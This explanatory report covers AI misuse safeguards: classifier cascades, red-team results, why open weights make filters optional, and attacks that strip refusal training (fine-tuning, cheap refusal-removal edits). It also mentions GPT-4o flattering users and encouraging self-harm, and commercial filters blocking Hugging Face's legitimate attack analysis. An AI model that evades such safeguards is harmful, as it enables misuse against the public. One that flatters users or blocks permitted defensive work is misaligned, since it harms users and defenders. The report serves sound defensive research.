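The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The system ran in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without blocking any. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, close to the 5% in the worked example, and would have refused 0.05%, or 50 exchanges in every 100,000.

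Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported for its first practical classifiers. The table's newer version of that design refused only 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The two systems in between refused slightly less than the final one. All four rates are low, and the measurements come from different periods, so the small differences between them probably matter less than the differences in cost.

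Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, making about 198,000 attempts for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

Anthropic's strict prototype from 2025 withstood more hours of red-teaming than the new system, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The new system achieved a comparable result while refusing almost no ordinary traffic, which is the best evidence so far that a strong filter can also be practical.

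The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is weaker. At the rate for the cascade of text filters, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one is little evidence of improvement. A bounty programme can also miss vulnerabilities. No red-teamer in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of text filters, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

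### Google's cascade for cyber misuse

Google's study of probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached similar conclusions about cost, on a subject where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. They measured weighted test error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.64% for the rolling-window probe they selected.

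In the paper's main table, one variant of this probe has an error of 2.50%, which is better than the smaller Flash-Lite's 3.71% but worse than Flash and Pro. This contradicts the paper's text, which says the variant outperforms all the language models. The best probes did come close to the best language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Flash and the selected probe also had quite different weaknesses:

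| Type of request | Error by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Error by the selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |

Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe when the attacks developed over several turns or were hidden in a story, perhaps because Flash could reason about the user's intent. The probe did better on known jailbreaks and wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions. Because the two classifiers make such different errors, they are good candidates for a cascade.

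The researchers built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe decided the clear cases in both directions, and Flash decided the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, Flash must have done only about 2% of the work it would do if it read every prompt. When Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade again had a lower error than either classifier alone.

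Sending Flash still more prompts eventually raised the error, because Flash began overturning more of the probe's correct decisions than its wrong ones. The probe also worked better with Flash than with the larger model, Pro, at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the study can't reliably rank the cascade, Flash and the probe by accuracy. The researchers also compared spending levels using the test data, which makes the best one look slightly better than it is. Neither problem casts much doubt on the cost saving, because it is so large. A host can be fairly confident that the cascade does about as well as Flash for far less money, but much less confident that it does better.

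Anthropic's red-teaming results were more impressive than Google's, but the systems did different jobs. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that Anthropic's probe uses every layer and classifies whole exchanges about weapons, while Google's uses one layer and classifies only prompts about cyberattacks. Defensive security work often looks like an attack, while innocent reasons to ask for help with nerve agents are less common. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

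OpenAI also backs up the probes that monitor its own AI agents with an AI reviewer, automated investigation and human responders. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring OpenAI expanded in August 2026 increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20%.

### Cascades without access to activations

An API customer can't run probes, but it can put a small text filter in front of a large one. Anthropic's cascade of text filters was about as hard to break as its single exchange classifier and used less than a fifth as much compute. Access to activations then cut the compute to about an eighth of that.

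The saving depends mostly on the size of the small filter, because it runs on all the traffic. Suppose a customer screens its traffic with a guard model of 300 million weights and escalates 10% of exchanges to a model with 8 billion. If cost is proportional to the number of weights, the small model costs about 4% as much as running the large one on everything, and the escalated exchanges add another 10%, so the customer pays about 14% of the full price.

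Such a small model may miss harmful requests that the large one would have caught, and those requests will never reach the large one. The customer can measure this by running both models on the same sample of known harmful requests and counting those that only the small model misses. Two text filters are also more likely than a probe and a text filter to wrongly flag the same harmless requests, so the customer should measure the large model's false-alarm rate on the exchanges that the small one escalates, rather than on ordinary traffic.

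## What releasing the weights does to each safeguard

A cascade protects a model only while every request has to pass through it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the cascade, and the developer will not see their requests.

Releasing a model's weights weakens the safeguards inside the model, which outsiders can now reach, and makes text filters optional. A text filter is a separate program, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external tools as valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. Probes and steering are also optional, because they work only if the software running the model includes them.

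Refusal training and circuit breakers come with every downloaded copy, but anyone who holds the weights can try to remove them.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | A separate program | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
| Probe | A separate program that reads activations | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
| Steering | The software that runs the model | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
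| Refusal training | The weights | Every copy starts with it, but its holder can train or edit it away |
| Circuit breaker | The weights | Every copy starts with it, but its holder can train or edit it away |
| Training data without dangerous material | Knowledge missing from the weights | Every copy lacks the knowledge until someone supplies it |
| Logs and account bans | The developer's service | They cover only people who still use that service |
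| Later fixes | New weights or classifiers | They reach only people who choose to install them |

Optional safeguards still do some good. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rates the available methods and considers external safeguards useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components for other developers' products. A bank that downloads a model and a filter, for example, has good reason to run both. Companies that host a released model can also add monitors like the ones Goodfire built for Kimi K3, but these cover only their own customers.

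### Bans, logs and repairs

The developer of a hosted model can repair its safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model but could not make its users switch to it.

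Websites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removing a model does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Products built on the model keep its flaws until the companies that made them update them.

Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer does not choose when it happens and may not know that it has. A hosted model's filters and probes therefore protect the public only as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they warn that data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

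### How much effort removal takes

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any known safeguard in a model's weights. Developers can therefore realistically aim only for tamper resistance, which means making safeguards laborious to remove.

By that standard, the methods available so far are weak. AISI reports that attackers can undo training designed to resist tampering in minutes, using dozens of examples. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the safeguards of open-weight models are much easier to remove than those of closed ones, but add that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them.

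However, only one person needs the skill to remove a safeguard, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. If removal costs $10,000 in computing and expert time and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 per user. Tamper resistance therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring a typical user.

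Releasing a model's weights removes more protection when the hosted version was well defended. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system and over seven hours on another released six months later. Open-weight models took far less time to jailbreak than the well-defended hosted systems, but about as long as the poorly defended ones.

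Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on attacking computer systems. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests, and AISI did not have to change the weights of either model. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals.

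### Kimi K3, tested days before its release

The next large open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, received an official assessment while its developer could still change its plans for releasing the weights. Moonshot made the model available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's cyber abilities and released their results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

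Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected networks that the attacker has already entered.

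One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But the chance per attempt matters less once the weights are public. Someone who launches the same attack 20 times on a hosted service gives the host 20 chances to notice, while someone with a private copy is limited only by the cost of computing and the chance that the target notices.

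Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so publishing the weights removed little existing cyber protection. But Moonshot gave up the ability to add protection for everyone later, such as a probe or filter in front of the model.

The assessment reports no tests of a fine-tuned version. AISI recommends such tests before an open-weight release, to estimate the worst that someone could do with the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way and reported that even versions trained for harmful purposes stayed below its threshold for high capability. A developer can use such evidence to justify a release without assuming that any safeguard will survive it.

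### Training against simulated attacks

Developers can try to prepare a model so that its safeguards survive tampering. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which checks the model's current behavior, TAR checks how the model would behave after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

Its training has two levels, one inside the other:

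- Inner level: start from the current weights *θ* and simulate several steps of harmful fine-tuning. Call the resulting weights *θ*′.
- Outer level: adjust *θ* to minimise the average of *L*(refusal, *θ*′) over many simulated attacks, plus *λL*(ordinary use, *θ*).

*L*(refusal, *θ*′) is a penalty that falls as the attacked model becomes more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it. *L*(ordinary use, *θ*) is a penalty on the model before any attack, and it rises if the model gets worse at predicting good answers to harmless requests or if its activations on those requests move away from the original model's. The number *λ* sets how much ordinary use counts.

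Two versions of a model might both refuse 99% of harmful requests before the simulated attack, but afterwards one might refuse 5% and the other 60%. Ordinary refusal training doesn't push the model towards either version, while TAR pushes it towards the second.

The simulation is also the method's weak point. Each adjustment requires simulating an attack first, so the simulated attacks have to be short. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps when they trained models with TAR. A real attacker can take thousands of steps or use an attack unlike the simulated ones.

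Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided not to use TAR in *Deep Ignorance* because it needs a lot of computing power and is delicate to train. They cite two studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated subjects.

### A model that breaks when attacked

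Another method, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Training works by computing a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how changing each weight would affect the penalty. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful text with the gradient for ordinary text and minimises the cosine between them:

*L* = cos(gradient on harmful text, gradient on ordinary text)

If the gradients are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. Any small change to the weights that makes this model better at harmful text then makes it worse at ordinary text. An attacker who keeps making such changes should end up with a model that is not much use for anything.

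Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against attackers who only try to stop the model from refusing, without fine-tuning it. The researchers applied an edit that takes little compute and no training to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often it complied with requests from three collections. Each cell gives the rate before and after the edit.

| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
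|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection, since its trap works only if the attacker trains the model. TAR did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because a separate table in the same paper gives 77% instead of 33% for what appears to be the same HarmBench test.

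A request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, so the full success rate overstates how harmful a single altered model is. But ten variants chosen in advance reached 85% of that rate on average, which means the attack does not need a long search.

The original claims were about fine-tuning, so these results do not contradict them. They show that developers had tested the safeguards against a demanding attack and overlooked an easier one. When Kuo and colleagues added the easier attack to the training, attack success rates fell by only 10% to 20%.

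### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous knowledge that a refusal leaves in place. It trains a finished model further to suppress its abilities in a particular field. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of abilities related to biological threats and generating realistic nude images. They report that unlearning can make a model substantially safer, though some legitimate uses are lost, and that researchers have struggled to make the effect last.

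One explanation is that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what the model has learned, and that further training on a related task quickly restores the ability.

Their own experiments with circuit breakers support this. They used circuit breakers to suppress biology knowledge in a model with 6.9 billion weights, which worked well until they trained the model further. Even fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that isn't focused on biology, rapidly made the circuit breakers ineffective.

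A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to retest its safeguards afterwards, even if the training data was harmless.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Stopping a model from learning something might be easier than making it forget. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material relevant to biological weapons.

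Their filter is a cascade like the ones that protect hosted models, but it checks training documents. A list of keywords cleared about 92% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier could then be used to identify which of the rest to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For their strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the keywords. This removed 8.4% of the main training data, inevitably including many harmless documents.

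The researchers tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless, but the knowledge needed to answer them would help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

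O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, to try to teach them what they had missed. The models resisted this far better than models with circuit breakers did, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone the circuit breakers, restored no biology knowledge.

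The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which comes to about $140 at an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. The same training would cost far more on a model with trillions of weights. Still, the experiment shows resistance only to an attack that a hobbyist could afford, and a well-funded group could train for much longer on better material.

A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. When the prompt included a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it about as well as the unfiltered model. Anyone who connects a filtered model to a search engine can therefore supply what the filter removed, although a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. Circuit breakers prevented the models from using the passages, so they complement filtering. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning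 and supplied passages together.

For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing material.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This did not work better than filtering alone, and it often improved the models' scores. They suspect the false documents still familiarised the models with biology and helped them guess.

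Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but works less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers found that one version of filtering had no effect on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders cannot tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

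### Whether missing knowledge makes relearning slow

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) disputes that filtering makes a model hard to tamper with. It presents a mathematical argument and a new test of the models from *Deep Ignorance*.

Rosati and colleagues argue that a model can lack some information entirely and still learn it quickly. A chemist who has never seen a particular recipe will learn it faster than a novice because the chemist already knows related chemistry. The researchers construct a simple model whose output contains no information about the correct answers, but which learns them in a single step of training. A developer therefore can't show that relearning will be slow just by showing that the information is missing.

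The researchers describe a case in which a model keeps all the information from a harmful example, but later training on harmless examples hides the example's effect on the model's behaviour. In experiments with a small language model on ordinary tasks, material from late in training was generally quicker to recover than the same amount from earlier.

Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds, and the researchers used this for the new test. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio, starting from both the released weights and a modified version that takes little compute to make and produces exactly the same outputs.

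| Model | Steps to 60% accuracy on the training material | Final accuracy on the training material | Final accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After the change, the filtered model learned the training material just as well as the unfiltered one did. The unfiltered model could also be made to look more tamper-resistant than the filtered one, with no data removed. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once an attacker takes this into account.

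The table does not fully support such a strong conclusion. On questions outside the training material, which are the better measure of knowledge, the change cut the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 percentage points to 6. With only three runs per model, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The researchers had also sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. Comparing both at their fastest would show more clearly how much filtering slows an attacker down.

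The two studies also tested different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for about 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues used 293 steps. Such short training may partly teach a model how to do well on a multiple-choice test. The filtered model's score of 45.3% is about the same as the score from always choosing the longest answer on the full test.

The mathematical argument is stronger than the experiment. Filtering may still help in practice, but the argument shows that a developer can't infer tamper resistance from the absence of dangerous data. The developer has to measure how quickly the model relearns, and the tests should include attackers who first change the weights to speed up learning.

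### Removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion weights, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It kept the model's general coding skills and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

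In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Anthropic's June 2026 model at attacking three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the filtering achieved, because they have no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. Without filtering, the model might have been considerably better at cyberattacks. Moonshot also aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would push cyber capability beyond that of any existing model. Matching a closed model from several months earlier is consistent with that goal.

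Even so, the result suggests that filtering is poorly suited to preventing cyber misuse. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it, and a model that is excellent at writing and debugging software already has most of that skill. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap between offensive and defensive work as an open question for filtering. Filtering is more promising for biology, because a general-purpose model can do most of its work without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

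### Fine-tuning through an API

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API can weaken its refusals and circuit breakers much as people who hold the weights can. Several of the studies Casper and colleagues cite on tampering used such fine-tuning services. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that fine-tuning access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

The host would lose several advantages by publishing the weights, including the ability to read a customer's examples before training and reject harmful ones. The host also needs to test the resulting model, because the Wikipedia experiment shows that even harmless examples can undo a safeguard.

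Such a test can be small. If the original model refuses 99% of a set of 200 harmful requests and the customer's copy refuses 90%, the number of requests answered rises from about 2 to about 20, which is far too big a change to be due to chance. The host can run the test automatically for every customer and hold back any copy that fails. It could also repeat the refusal or circuit-breaker training on the copy, though it would then have to check that the copy still does what the customer wanted.

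The customer cannot switch off the safeguards around the model. Text filters work as before, unless the training has taught the model to write in a way they can't read. Every request still goes through the host's computers, so the host can log it, ban the account or withdraw the copy.

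## Choosing how to release a model, given its safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair or withdraw every copy later, so it has to judge the risk before release. It can measure what the model can do without its safeguards, list the safeguards that the planned form of release would keep, compare the remaining risk with what malicious users can already get, and then choose a form of release.

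Two invented models show how the steps work. Wren is a small model for tutoring and translation, with 8 billion weights. Osprey is a large model for programming that uses 200 billion weights for each token.

### Measuring what the model can do without safeguards

Tests of a finished product show only what the safeguards let through. The developer also needs to test a stripped copy, which it has trained to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at the misuse in question. Suppose both developers run 200 simulated cyberattacks, with these results:

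| Share of test attacks completed | Wren | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards on | 1% | 3% |
| By a stripped copy | 4% | 60% |
| By the best model that anyone can already download, also stripped | 20% | 20% |

With safeguards on, Wren completes two attacks and Osprey completes six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the tests on copies with the safeguards removed show that one model is far more dangerous than the other.

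*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing for the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, because ordinary users can download whatever that group produces. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training versions of it for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models. Even these versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

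Testing a copy of the model with its safeguards removed shows only what the testers managed to get out of it. Someone else may train it better, or connect it to better tools a year later. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. They also recommend repeating the affected tests after any major change, such as new training data, new tools or a different form of release.

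Developers that never intend to publish weights need this measurement too, because it shows how much depends on their safeguards and what someone who stole the weights would gain. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Later tests used the access that OpenAI planned for security professionals instead of the default settings. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

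By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had put in this category.

### Listing the safeguards that each form of release keeps

The next step is to work out which safeguards would still operate after release.

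| Form of release | Safeguards that remain | What the developer can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with the same safeguards for everyone | Filters, probes, steering, safeguards in the weights, logs and bans | All of it, including the release itself |
| Hosted, with looser safeguards for vetted users | Identity checks, logs, bans and any filters left on | Any customer's access |
| Download for approved users only | Identity checks, contracts and safeguards in the weights | Future downloads, but not existing copies |
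| Open weights | Safeguards in the weights, until someone removes them | Almost nothing |

A staged release moves a model down this list over time, and the developer can stop if one stage reveals a problem.

Even a hosted model may not be equally protected everywhere. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI restricts access to its cyber models more on other companies' platforms and for customers whose data it does not retain, because it can see less of who is using the model and why. A developer should therefore list the safeguards separately for each way customers reach the model, since a filter on the chat service may not cover the API.

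For a model with open weights, the list is so short that the figure to use is the one for the stripped copy, which is 4% for Wren and 60% for Osprey. For a hosted model, the relevant figure lies between the test results with and without safeguards, depending on how well the safeguards withstand attack.

### Comparing the remaining risk with what is already available

A release adds risk only to the extent that it gives malicious users something they could not easily get before. This added risk is called marginal risk. A stripped Wren completes 4% of the test attacks, while a stripped copy of a model that anyone can download completes 20%. Even allowing for a sampling error of about three percentage points, Wren would not help an attacker who had that model. A stripped Osprey would complete three times as many test attacks as any model the attacker could download.

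Hosting Osprey lowers an attacker's chance of success per attempt from 60% with a private, stripped copy to the 3% in the table, if its safeguards stop 95% of the attacks that the stripped copy could complete. If attempts were independent, an attacker using the hosted model would have a 46% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but only about 9% if the host banned the account after three. With the stripped copy, the chance would be 84% after two attempts. Real attempts are not independent and banned users can open new accounts, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why limits on accounts are an important part of what hosting adds.

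Developers have to compare a new model's capabilities with those a malicious user can already obtain. A closed model with strong safeguards may be very capable, but that capability is not freely available. Moonshot aimed to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from exceeding any existing model at cyberattacks. If the existing models include ones that only vetted customers can use without strict safeguards, a release could meet that goal and still greatly increase everyone else's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

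On the other hand, what is already available includes badly guarded hosted models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested several leading models in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that someone with FAR.AI's tools would need to spend about $58 to find a reliable way past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5.

Judging each release only against the last one can also hide a large change. If ten releases each raise the available capability by 5%, the total increase is 63%, even if no single release looks alarming. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release. A developer could do this by also comparing its model with what was available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

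### The case for restriction and the case for openness

Wren's low marginal risk makes it a good candidate for open release. Osprey is harder, because withholding its weights would have costs too.

Supporters of restriction emphasise that nobody can take back published weights. If Osprey's developer keeps the weights private, it can still publish them later, but if it publishes them and then finds that they help attackers more than expected, it has no remedy. This gives an uncertain developer a reason to wait, even if it thinks release would probably do more good than harm.

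Once a model's weights are public, the developer also can't monitor how people use the model or notice new kinds of misuse. Responsibility becomes harder to trace, because several people in different countries may modify the model before someone causes harm with it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

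Supporters of open release argue first that outsiders need a model's weights to study its internals, check its developer's claims and develop new safeguards. Much of the published work on steering and circuit breakers used Llama, Qwen and other open-weight models. Without such models, most of what the public knows about safeguards would come from the companies that sell models.

Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, and let people adapt a model to a language its developer neglected. Companies that host an open-weight model can build their own probes, as Goodfire did for Kimi K3.

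Defenders sometimes need a model without an outside company's safety filters. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the filters on leading commercial models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. A vetting programme could in principle meet this need, but only for organisations that joined before the emergency.

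The argument about power is that, without open-weight models, a few companies and countries would control who can use advanced AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 had regions with GPUs. Organisations elsewhere can download a trained model even if they could never afford to train one. This benefit is greatest for small models like Wren, which run on ordinary hardware. Few organisations in those countries could run a model the size of Osprey.

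Gomes also argues that restrictions can push use into places with less oversight. The evidence includes smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the chips are hardware and the tools were public services, so neither example shows what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. A more direct concern is that users who cannot get one company's weights will download another's, which may be less carefully made.

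Hosted models can be misused too. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) noted that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise a hosted model's safety training for less than $0.20. Someone can also use a well-guarded model's harmless outputs to make an unguarded model better at harmful tasks.

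These examples show that hosting alone does not make a model safe. Hosting may still be less risky than publishing, because a host that learns of a weakness can fix it for all its customers. FAR.AI's tests also suggest that the best hosted safeguards had improved considerably by mid-2026.

Much of the disagreement depends on what other developers will do. If a rival is certain to publish an equally capable model next month, keeping Osprey's weights private achieves little. The delay is usually longer than a month. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, and the key update put the gap at less than a year. In December 2026, AISI found that, on three simulated networks, an open-weight model performed as well as a closed model from June.

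Withholding the weights of a leading model may therefore give defenders about six months. That time can be valuable against cyber misuse if the developer gives defenders early access and they fix the flaws the model finds. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, may take years, so most of that work would still be undone after six months.

### Choosing a form of release

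Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards and retrained it, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. Assigning a model to a zone takes judgement, because the framework doesn't set a single score that separates one zone from the next.

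Wren is rated green, so its developer can publish the weights together with a guard model, the test results and a description of the model's known weaknesses. The guard model will help schools that want to avoid accidents, but the release decision did not rely on it.

Osprey's developer should host the model with strong safeguards, give vetted security teams looser ones, and keep the weights private for now, because there is a large gap between the stripped copy and what attackers can already download. The gap also means the developer has to protect the weights from theft, since a thief would get the 60% version.

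Anthropic offers a model in this way. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strict cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5.

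Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and Fable's safeguards distinguish it from Mythos. Only a host can maintain this distinction, because if Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI restricted Astra in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions. OpenAI planned to extend them later to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk, the model refused a wider range of cyber requests. So the same weights could serve at least three groups of users with different limits.

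These arrangements inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Vetted users also still need monitoring, because an employee of an approved company might misuse the model, or a criminal might take over the company's account.

A developer can reverse a hosted release almost at once. Anthropic did so on 12 June 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The US government had placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

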